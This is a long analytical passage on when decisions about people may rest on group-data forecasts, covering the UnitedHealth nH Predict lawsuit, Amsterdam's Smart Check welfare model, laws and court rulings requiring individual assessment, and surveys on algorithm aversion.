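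The complaint alleges that the insurer knew nH Predict had a "90% error rate", which is the most famous number in the case and also the weakest. People were still sharing the allegation as breaking news in September 2026, when Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, explained that the lawsuit was almost three years old. The plaintiffs base the number on their belief that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, but they also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure they took from data on a different kind of insurance.

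If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. We would know that 180 denials were mistaken, but not how many of the 99,800 unchallenged ones were. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be far below 90%. It would still be an error rate for denials, not for forecasts of how long people stay.

### The insurer's account

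UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to refuse care. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, all nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator isn't sure a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 doctors reviews the patient's own clinical information and decides without relying on the forecast. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and help schedule their reviews of each case. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, again rejects the central allegations.

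If this is accurate, the forecast mainly influences when the insurer examines a patient, and a doctor decides whether she keeps her cover. If the plaintiffs are right, the forecast determines whether she keeps it, and the examination is a formality.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) cited a Senate investigation which found that the insurer's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This often-cited increase fits both versions. Staff who followed the forecast blindly could have caused it, but so could honest reviews that happened earlier or more often, since a patient whom nobody reviews doesn't lose her cover. naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures along with its software, which makes the forecast's effect even harder to isolate.

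### A lawsuit about who made the decision

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. They rest on the insurer's written promise to members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, so the remaining question is whether the insurer kept that promise.

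As of late 2026, no court has found that the insurer did what the plaintiffs allege. The March 2026 order required the insurer to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers intended, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The insurer may withhold the source code and the underlying data. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

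All three diagnoses appear in the complaint. Length of stay is a different target from medical need, and it may partly reflect when insurers stopped paying for earlier patients. The plaintiffs also accuse the company of caring too little about wrongful denials, because these denials save it money. But their main objection is that the decisions had the wrong basis, because members were owed a doctor's judgement of their individual needs and got a model's output.

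The judge's ruling has made individual assessment more prominent in the case. An insurer can break a contract that promises decisions by clinicians even if every forecast is correct, so accuracy is now almost irrelevant to what the plaintiffs must prove. The case is still not purely a demand for individual assessment, because the patients also claimed they were wrongly denied care and may have cared about that much more. Those claims failed because federal law overrides them. The contract does show that the insurer thought human decisions were worth promising. Medicare guidance and a Californian law, SB 1120, now also require insurers to consider the individual patient.

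### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud check

Amsterdam's Smart Check model predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation. Other Dutch authorities had already harmed innocent people with biased algorithms, and Amsterdam was trying hard to avoid a scandal. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* describes a city that wanted its model to be fair, open and useful to citizens. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it did investigate, avoid bias, and do better than its caseworkers.

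Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant's housing, income, assets, earlier benefits and similar matters. Gender and ethnicity were not among them, though some of the facts might correlate with these. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see which facts raised the score, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

A flag did not mean rejection. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, explains that one employee checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit them at home.

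The developers trained the model on past investigations, which caused two problems. The label "investigation-worthy" was partly a matter of opinion, as the city admitted. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The second problem can make scores very misleading. Suppose half the training cases deserved investigation, compared with 7% of real applications, and the two sets were otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56, the threshold, means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Multiplying by 7/93 to adjust for the lower rate among real applications gives odds of about 0.096 to 1. An applicant at the threshold would then have about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, not 56%. This is only an illustration, because the 7% is the caseworkers' rate and not the true one. But Lighthouse also concluded that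 the threshold was probably too low.

### Four ways to count a wrongful flag

The city wanted to treat different groups equally, so it had to decide what to equalise. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
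| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who merited no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model flagged non-Dutch people more often, and a larger share of them faced suspicion for no good reason. Yet when it did flag a non-Dutch person, it was more likely to be right. A critic can therefore call the same model biased against either group. (The figures also imply that about half of the applicants in this sample merited investigation, so they don't show how many people the model would have flagged in normal use.)

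Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The Australian department never seems to have made such a deliberate decision about how to weigh errors.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. To fix this, the developers gave more weight to training cases in which Western applicants merited investigation or non-Western applicants did not, and the gap almost disappeared.

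In mid-2023 the city tried the adjusted model on real incoming applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, though it was meant to reduce them, and those investigations were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to find a problem. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

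Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse did not think it would have explained or removed the reversed bias. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the city ran the analyses itself, to protect applicants' privacy, and couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results. The old system was also biased. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people.

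Smart Check fits both the wrong-target and the wrong-error-weights explanations. The model learned from officials' past opinions about who deserved investigation, and the city worried most about how needless investigations were distributed. The city had publicly promised less inconvenience for people entitled to help, equal treatment, and final decisions made by humans. It abandoned Smart Check because the model didn't deliver the first two, so we don't know whether residents would have accepted a version that did.

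### Choosing whom to examine

Smart Check could not refuse anyone money, so it should be easier to accept than a forecast that decides the outcome. An honest applicant could still get her benefit by showing her papers. A city that cannot investigate everybody also has to choose whom to investigate, and it is hard to see how it could rank people by what they deserve.

Using a forecast to choose whom to investigate can reduce the number of honest applicants who are investigated. Suppose 70 of 1,000 applications contain a serious problem, and the city has time to investigate 100. If it picks them at random, it will find about 7 problems and investigate about 93 people needlessly. If it uses a forecast instead, and 30 of the 100 applications flagged have a serious problem, it will find those 30 and investigate 70 people needlessly.

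However, the forecast may flag the same people each time they apply, which the lottery is unlikely to do. Suppose a tenant with an unusual but legal living arrangement applies three times. Her chance of being picked at random every time is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the model treats her living arrangement as a sign of fraud, it will probably flag her every time. She is an exception in the sense used earlier, and she eventually gets her money, but only after letting officials into her home and showing them her bank statements three times. Lighthouse describes such investigations as stressful and sometimes traumatising.

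So using a forecast only to select people for examination largely answers the objection about what the decision is based on, but leaves an objection about how errors are weighed. The city still has to decide how many needless investigations it would accept to prevent one wrongful payment, and how often the same person may be needlessly investigated.

Some people object anyway. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, by Braun, Geiger and Guo, reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights campaigner who advised the city informally, was shocked to hear of the plan to score every welfare applicant. He heard about it in February 2023, before the pilot, so he can't have been reacting to its results, though earlier scandals gave him reason to expect bad ones. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust in AI only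 slightly. Unlike an appeal, though, Smart Check's human investigation came before a decision.

The effect of being overlooked also depends on what people are being selected for. A welfare applicant whom Smart Check overlooked got her money without difficulty. ImpactPro, mentioned earlier, picked people for extra care, so a sick patient it overlooked could miss out on help, and no examination would follow to correct the mistake.

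### When an examination becomes a formality

Robodebt also began by asking claimants a question. If officials had required evidence of actual fortnightly earnings before raising any debt, averaging would have been a crude way to choose whom to ask. It became a way to decide who owed money because a debt followed if the claimant didn't answer. In Amsterdam, by contrast, a flagged application still had to be investigated.

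The 2026 settlement makes a similar distinction. It gives no compensation to people who answered the department's letter and whose debts the department then calculated from the income information they supplied. Five formal objections concerned this exclusion, one on the ground that these people had suffered despite doing nothing wrong. The distinction is based on which debts were legally valid, not on how distressing the letters were.

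An examination can also become a formality if the examiner isn't free to disagree with the forecast. A nurse who could lose her job for recommending a longer stay than the forecast isn't giving the patient much of an individual assessment, even if she reads all the medical notes. The American case may provide evidence on this, because the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators.

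To test whether the forecast influences the decision as well as the date of the review, some reviewers could judge the same cases without seeing it. If they kept patients in care noticeably longer than colleagues who had seen the forecast, it would be influencing the decision. Counting how often staff depart from the forecast would not be enough, since careful examiners will usually agree with a good one.

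## Laws and judgments that require a decision about the individual

UnitedHealth's contract promised members decisions by clinicians, but the company could have left that promise out. In some areas, lawmakers and judges have required a decision about the individual. Their laws and judgments are useful evidence of what people want, because legislators have to win votes for their bills and judges have to give reasons. They also reflect lobbying. For example, the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored a state law that reserves certain decisions for clinicians.

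### Health insurance in the United States

The most explicit rule is in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (6 February 2024), a memo to private insurers from CMS, the federal agency in charge of Medicare. Asked whether new regulations stopped insurers from using algorithms in coverage decisions, the agency answered that software could help, but that "an algorithm that determines coverage based on a larger data set instead of" the patient's own medical history, doctor's recommendations or clinical notes would break the rules.

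The memo's main example resembles the dispute over nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it must not stop paying because of the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. If she appeals, the insurer has to prove that it was right to stop paying.

The regulation behind the memo, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists what insurers must consider, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. It doesn't mention algorithms, but CMS reasoned from the list that a forecast could not replace the items on it. Anyone designing such a system could have drawn the same conclusion before the memo came out. In April 2025, CMS decided not to adopt a separate proposal called "Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence"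 (CMS, 2025), but the list in the regulation stayed the same.

California has a similar rule for other health insurers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) requires software that reviews requests for care to use the patient's clinical history and circumstances, and forbids it to base its determination "solely on a group dataset". Only a licensed clinician who has considered the patient's case, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

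The law makes no exception for software that is more accurate than clinicians. It separately requires insurers to review their software to improve its accuracy. The ban applies whether or not group data leads to mistakes, though the legislators may have believed that it does.

Other states have followed. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen with rules on AI in insurers' decisions about care. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists the newest laws, three of which (in Alabama, Colorado and Washington) limit the use of group data. Those in Georgia, Iowa and Utah mainly require a human to be in charge of refusals, and Illinois's regulates billing codes. Bills in New Hampshire and Louisiana died, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's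 *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) passed by 49 votes to 0 and 94 to 0, with no votes against it from either party.

Legislators rarely explain which of the three diagnoses they have in mind. The Colorado General Assembly gave an unusually full list of reasons at the start of *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027. It said that health care decisions need "individualized understanding", that AI cannot comprehend things like grief and trauma, that clinicians can be accountable for their decisions, and that automated refusals may compound bias. Some of these reasons are worries about mistakes and others would apply even to a perfect forecast, but the legislature didn't rank them.

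These laws also treat refusals more strictly than approvals. Washington requires human review for refusals but lets algorithms approve requests without it, and Colorado allows software to speed up approvals. This suggests that legislators give more weight to wrongful refusals than to wrongful approvals. It is also what we would expect if patients had a right to individual assessment, since a patient who gets the care she asked for has no reason to insist on that right.

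### A lookout and a gunman

In June 1974 four men robbed a convenience store in North Carolina. According to the prosecution, Luby Waxton shot the cashier dead while James Woodson kept lookout from the car. Woodson had been drinking heavily, and Waxton had hit him and threatened to kill him to make him sober up and come along. The other two men testified for the prosecution and pleaded guilty to lesser offences. State law made death the only sentence for first-degree murder, so Waxton and Woodson both received it.

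In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to overturn the death sentences. Three of them wrote in the main opinion that the law treated everyone convicted of the offence as part of a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". They held that respect for human dignity required the sentencer to consider the offender's character and the circumstances of the crime before imposing death.

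On the same day, however, the Court upheld a Texas law that required juries to decide whether a murderer would probably be violent again. In that case, *Jurek v. Texas*, the Court accepted prediction as part of the decision to impose a death sentence, provided the jury could hear evidence about the particular defendant.

The three justices supported their view by citing early American juries, which often refused to convict murderers when a conviction meant automatic death. Pennsylvania responded in 1794 by limiting the death penalty to the worst murders, but juries kept refusing to convict. Starting with Tennessee in 1838, states let juries choose the sentence. Jurors had therefore acted for decades on the view that a murder conviction should not automatically mean death before legislators wrote it into law, and someone who read their verdicts only as findings about who had killed whom would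 have missed it.

The constraint applied to little beyond the death penalty. The three justices wrote that in other cases individualised sentencing was "enlightened policy rather than a constitutional imperative". In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991) the Court allowed a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing a large amount of cocaine, but in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) it forbade mandatory life without parole for people who were under 18 at the time of their crime.

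### Pension contributions set by sex

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart* (1978) comes closer to being about population prediction. Because women live longer on average, the department made them pay more than men towards the same monthly pension. Grubbs (1978), in *Manhart Case Brief Submitted By Society and Academy*, a report for fellow actuaries, put the difference at 15%.

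The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that women generally live longer than men but held that this generalisation "cannot justify disqualifying an individual to whom it does not apply". The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against any *individual* because of sex, and many women die earlier than the average man. Those women had taken home less pay and would get nothing extra in return. Chief Justice Burger dissented on this point, arguing that an employer cannot know when any particular employee will die and that it is rational to rely on mortality tables.

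Burger was right that nobody could identify the women who would die early, but the ruling didn't require anyone to do so. The department had about 10,000 male employees and 2,000 female ones. If each man paid $100 a month and each woman $115, the total would be 10,000 × $100 + 2,000 × $115 = $1,230,000. Charging everyone the same amount would raise that total at $1,230,000/12,000 = $102.50 per employee. A woman who will die at 66 would still pay based on an average lifespan, but the average would cover all employees instead of only women.

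In *Manhart*, the Court spoke of fairness to individuals but in effect required a larger group, with men and women combined. Because the Court accepted the accuracy of the tables, the case is strong evidence that an accurate forecast can rest on a forbidden basis, but it is poor evidence that people want individual assessment, since no one was assessed individually. The U.S. Supreme Court (1983) extended the rule in *Arizona v. Norris* to an employer's plan in which men and women paid in the same amount but women received less each month. The remedy was again to ignore sex.

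### Risk scores in Wisconsin and Canada

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with data about other people. Loomis's scores showed a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when he sentenced him to six years in prison.

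In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that a risk score based on group data violated his right to an individualised sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because the sentencing judge had other information about him and had said the sentence would have been the same without the score. But the court ruled that judges may not use such scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also warn judges that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

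These limits are hard to apply consistently. The court still allowed judges to use the scores to consider whether an offender could safely live under supervision in the community, which is often the same question as whether to send him to prison. A judge who has seen a high score may also find other reasons for a long sentence more convincing. The court in *Loomis* thought a group forecast shouldn't decide a sentence alone, but the ruling does little to stop one from influencing the sentence.

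The court also allowed COMPAS to take account of sex, reasoning that this made the scores more accurate. *Manhart* had rejected that kind of justification. The cases don't formally conflict, because they involved different laws and Loomis had not claimed a violation of his right to equal protection. But they show that American law does not always reject accurate generalisations about men and women.

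The objection in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) was about accuracy. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the Canadian prison service used to assess matters such as psychopathy and the risk of violence. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken this duty because it had known about the concern for years and had not done the research to address it.

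The judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, and they did not say that a validated tool would be unacceptable. Their reasoning implies that the service could comply by testing the tools and changing or dropping any that failed. *Ewert* therefore does not support a right to individual assessment, although a prisoner who wanted one might have brought the same case.

### European rules on automated decisions

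Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

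Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person or a machine decides, so it only loosely matches the distinction between assessment and prediction. It covers a computer that marks an important exam alone, but not a bank clerk who refuses everyone from certain postcodes. Its exceptions also make it closer to a set of conditions than a ban, and people can give up its protection by consenting.

The EU's highest court read the article broadly in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan after a bad score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it refused to give details. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise,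 companies could avoid the rule by having one firm calculate the score and another act on it.

The EU's AI Act contains a narrower but firmer rule, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics, with no exception for accurate systems. One of its introductory paragraphs explains that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour", and lists nationality, number of children, debt and type of car among the characteristics that are not enough to judge someone on. This reasoning is very close to the standard view of desert described earlier.

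The ban doesn't cover systems that help humans assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, it also generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crimes will happen. A police force may therefore send more officers to a street because of past burglaries there. Residents may then be stopped more often, even though nobody has scored them individually.

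### Where the law accepts group rules

A week before *Woodson*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976). Massachusetts made its uniformed state police retire at 50 because fitness tends to decline with age. Robert Murgia had passed a thorough medical examination four months before he had to leave and was still able to do the job. The Court upheld the rule anyway, because the Constitution didn't require the state to rely instead on the medical examinations it already gave its officers.

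The judgment shows that the Constitution allowed such a rule, but it isn't evidence that people were happy with it. In 1986 Congress abolished compulsory retirement for most American workers, with exceptions for jobs like policing. Age limits for voting, drinking and driving attract less opposition, perhaps because almost everyone eventually reaches them. A sixteen-year-old who is mature enough to vote can do so in two years, whereas the retirement rule excluded Murgia permanently.

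Sentencing tables also restrict individual judgement. The US federal table combines 43 levels of offence seriousness with six categories of criminal history. At level 20, the recommended range is 33 to 41 months for someone with little or no record and 70 to 87 months for someone in the highest category. The range is based on what the offender has done rather than on a prediction from group data, but the table leaves out a great deal about the person. Judges have been free to depart from it since *United States v. Booker* (2005).

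In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court let the government combine individual evidence with general rules when deciding whether people who applied for disability benefits could find other work. Officials first had to establish each applicant's physical ability, age, education and experience from evidence about that person. They then used a table to determine whether enough suitable jobs existed in the country, which vocational experts had previously assessed case by case. The Court thought this was fair because the number of such jobs doesn't depend on the applicant. Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid, could dispute what she was able to do, but not the government's general finding about the job market.

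Insurance pricing is based on groups, and most legal limits on it forbid particular factors. The EU's highest court ended pricing by sex from December 2012. California voters went further in 1988, approving a car insurance rule that gives most weight to a driver's own safety record, then to miles driven and years of experience. In health insurance, the Affordable Care Act instead restricts pricing based on individual health. Insurers can charge older people more, within a limit, but cannot charge customers more for being ill, because people want sick customers to get affordable insurance.

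The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by computer alone if they tell the people affected and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnicity. So for many decisions Parliament accepted a human review that people have to request, much as the Robodebt settlement offers an individual assessment to claimants who want one.

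### How much does "solely" rule out?

Many of these rules forbid something only as the sole basis for a decision. They differ in what they forbid and in how much else they require.

| Rule | What cannot be the sole basis | What else the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare guidance (CMS) | A larger data set or a predicted length of stay | The patient's history, doctor's recommendations and notes, and a new assessment before care ends |
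| California (California Legislature) | A group dataset | Clinical history and circumstances "as applicable", and a clinician for refusals |
| Colorado (Colorado General Assembly) | Group data "without reference to the individual's data" | Clinical history and circumstances "as applicable", and a clinician's approval for refusals |
| Washington (Washington State Legislature) | A group data set | Clinical history "including demographic data", circumstances, and a clinician for refusals |
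| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated processing | Human involvement, unless an exception applies |
| AI Act | Profiling or personality traits | Objective facts linked to a crime |

A rule against relying "solely on a group dataset" forbids almost nothing if read literally. Even a crude table of average stays can't be used without the patient's age or diagnosis, so every forecast uses some information about the individual. Colorado's wording makes this reading easier, because looking up a patient's age arguably counts as referring to her data. Washington treats demographic data as part of a patient's history. The Maryland General Assembly passed a version that joins the kinds of individual evidence with "or", so one kind may be enough.

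People often describe these rules as stronger than they are. The American Medical Association summarised Maryland's law as requiring decisions based on the patient's history and circumstances "and not on group datasets", omitting the word "solely". The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats California's ban but doesn't define "solely" or "group dataset". Someone inferring what legislators wanted would probably do better to follow the laws' evident purpose, which is to ensure that a patient's own condition can affect the outcome.

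A small amount of individual evidence may not achieve this. Suppose a program scores requests for care from 0 to 100 and approves those that reach 50. It calculates

score = (1 − w)G + wN

where G reflects how similar patients fared, N reflects the patient's own notes, and w is the weight on the notes. If G is 40 and w is 0.05, even perfect notes give a score of only 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 43. The program considers the notes but will refuse her whatever they contain. They could save her only if w were at least one-sixth. If similar patients had fared worse and G were 10, w would have to be at least four-ninths.

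It is therefore better to ask whether evidence about this patient could have changed the decision than to count the facts considered. The Medicare guidance comes closest to requiring this, because under it an insurer must reassess the patient and keep paying if she still qualifies. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act similarly say that any additional evidence must be real, substantial and meaningful, so a police force couldn't avoid the ban by adding a trivial fact to a profile.

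Human review can raise the same problem, because someone who approves every recommendation without reading the file still satisfies a literal requirement that a machine not decide alone. European data protection authorities do not accept such approval as human review, and expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers its software flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic. Under the UK's new law, the test is likewise whether human involvement was "meaningful".

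Several American state laws are also meant to prevent reviews in name only. Washington requires the clinician to evaluate the specific clinical issues, and the National Law Review reports that reviewers in Utah must exercise independent medical judgement and that AI systems in Georgia must not override a clinician's judgement. It is difficult to check whether reviewers exercise their own judgement. Washington will require insurers to report the percentage of their refusals that involved help from AI, but that figure would not distinguish a reviewer who thinks carefully from one who just clicks "agree".

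A rule that only requires a human to decide doesn't guarantee individual assessment. A conscientious doctor could read a forecast, think hard about whether the statistics are sound, and refuse care based on group data without looking at the patient's notes. California and Washington guard against this by specifying both who must decide and what that person must consider.

### Which decisions attract the requirement

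The requirement is strongest for death sentences, predictions that someone will commit a crime, and refusals of medical care. In each case the decision is supposed to depend on what a person did or needs, and a mistake can do serious harm. *Woodson*, the AI Act's ban and the Medicare guidance apply even when a prediction is accurate, so within their scope they resemble hard constraints. The requirement is weaker in ordinary sentencing, because judges may use forecasts and legislatures may set mandatory terms.

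For credit and other significant automated decisions, European law mostly protects access to a human, with exceptions. Employment law forbids certain generalisations, such as those about sex, but an employer can often comply by using a different generalisation. The law usually does not require an individual decision for age limits or insurance prices. An insurer has to set a price before it knows who will crash or fall ill, so no completed conduct or present need can settle what each customer should pay.

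An AI system could learn a lot from these texts, but it would have to identify the purpose of each decision. If it generalised from the Medicare guidance and set health-insurance prices using customers' medical records, it would violate the Affordable Care Act.

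## Surveys and experiments on what people object to

Legislators seldom explain whether they require individual assessment to prevent mistakes or for some other reason. Researchers can ask people directly, and can change one feature of a decision at a time to see which change makes people object. They have done this for jobs, loans, insurance, medical care and welfare benefits. Most of the experiments, though, compare a machine with a human rather than prediction from group data with individual assessment.

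### "He isn't the same person"

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud while reading stories in which a computer made a decision that went against someone. The computer refused a loan or a promotion, charged a driver more for insurance, took a passenger off an overbooked flight, or froze a bank account on suspicion of money laundering.

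Most cases came with an explanation in one of four styles. In one case, Sarah, a 35-year-old driver, doesn't get the cheapest insurance. An *input influence* explanation lists how much each fact about her counted for or against her, and a *sensitivity* explanation lists how different each fact would have to be to change the result. A *demographic* explanation gives statistics for people of her age, sex or income. A *case-based* explanation describes one similar customer, Claire, who drove about as much as Sarah and had an accident the next year.

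Several participants clearly stated the wrong-basis objection, rejecting the comparison with other people. One said, "This is just simply reducing a human being to a percentage." Another thought it might be unfair to compare a man with others because "he isn't the same person". A third said that a lender should look at whether a woman could repay her loan, not at the "characteristics of others who couldn't". But other participants wanted to know how many past customers the computer had used, which is a question about accuracy, and one accepted more expensive insurance for a young man because young men have more accidents. Another was happy for a bank to refuse a man with existing debts because he had already shown he couldn't repay, which is also a forecast, but one based on his own conduct.

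Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments in which they asked participants, among other things, whether the person "deserved this outcome". In one, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation, or none, and the style made almost no difference. In the other, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person. They thought the process less fair with the case-based explanation than with the sensitivity explanation and, for loans, the outcome less deserved.

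The computer worked the same way whichever explanation people read. Perhaps people tolerate being compared with others until an example like Claire makes the comparison obvious. But one customer is also weak evidence, and a sensitivity explanation usefully tells people what they could change. Participants also may not have distinguished desert from fairness in general, because their ratings of the two correlated strongly (0.69).

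### Wanting a fuller assessment

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports five experiments on decisions about staff. In the first, 199 American online workers read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Those told that managers chose the people rated the fairness of the process at 4.92 out of 7 on average, while those told that an algorithm chose rated it at 4.21. The difference is half a standard deviation (written d = 0.50). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 64% of the time. The gap did not differ reliably between promotions and layoffs, so a dislike of bad outcomes doesn't explain it.

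These participants believed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, but gave less attention to qualities such as leadership and attitude. Newman and colleagues tested this idea on 1,654 employees of a private university who knew that changes to personnel policy were coming. Each employee read that either a team or an algorithm would decide on promotions, layoffs and pay, using either numbers, such as hours worked, or qualities, such as leadership skills. The algorithm lowered fairness ratings slightly (d = 0.11), and the use of numbers lowered them slightly more (d = 0.18), whether the team or the algorithm was deciding.

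The employees seem to have wanted a fuller individual assessment than the numbers provided. They gave lower ratings to a human team that counted hours, so dislike of machines can't explain those ratings. They weren't objecting to prediction from group data either, since an employee's hours are a fact about that employee. One of the qualities they preferred, "potential for growth", is itself a kind of forecast.

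Giving staff a small role in the decision did not make using an algorithm seem much fairer. In an experiment with 189 people, participants found a bonus scheme in which staff could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10% about as unfair as the algorithm alone. When staff made the decision and could consult an algorithm, participants found the scheme about as fair as one without any algorithm.

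Newman and colleagues think people rate algorithms as unfair because they expect algorithms to use incomplete information. If so, people object partly because they doubt the algorithms' accuracy. None of the five experiments told participants how often the humans or the algorithms were right. In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) report that people also complain, separately from suspecting bias, that algorithmic evaluation lacks respect and dignity.

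### Patients who expect to be exceptions

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use medical care from a machine than from a human, and would pay less for it. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", meaning that patients think a machine gives everyone standard treatment and will miss what is unusual about them.

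This worry can be reasonable even if the machine is as accurate as a doctor on average. Suppose both are right about 90 patients in 100. The doctor is right 90% of the time for every kind of patient, while the machine is right for 95% of the 90 typical patients and only 45% of the 10 unusual ones (85.5 + 4.5 = 90). An unusual patient should choose the doctor. She objects because she expects to be an exception, not because she rejects statistics. But most people can't be exceptions, so if many patients reason this way, most of them are wrong.

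One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of individual assessment. Participants knew that the human and the machine were equally accurate, and their reluctance to use the machine disappeared when the researchers described it as tailored to the patient. So they did not object to machines as such. But an unusual patient might reasonably expect tailored care to be more accurate for her, so even this experiment doesn't fully separate objections to how a decision is made from doubts about its accuracy.

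Three other experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, varied how well the machine performed. Participants compared it with a human on a scale from 1 to 7, where anything above 4 meant a preference for the machine. Average ratings ran from 4.64 to 5.25 when the machine was slightly better than the human, and from 5.48 to 5.97 when it was much better. Longoni and colleagues had stressed that people preferred a better human more strongly than they preferred a better machine. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) replied in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that people still chose the better machine every time, and that accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as the type of provider.

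In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had never claimed accuracy couldn't make up for people's dislike of a machine. People weigh that dislike against price and performance, so on average they have a finite λ, not a hard constraint. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) warned in a further reply that other researchers may still cite such studies as if accuracy couldn't compensate.

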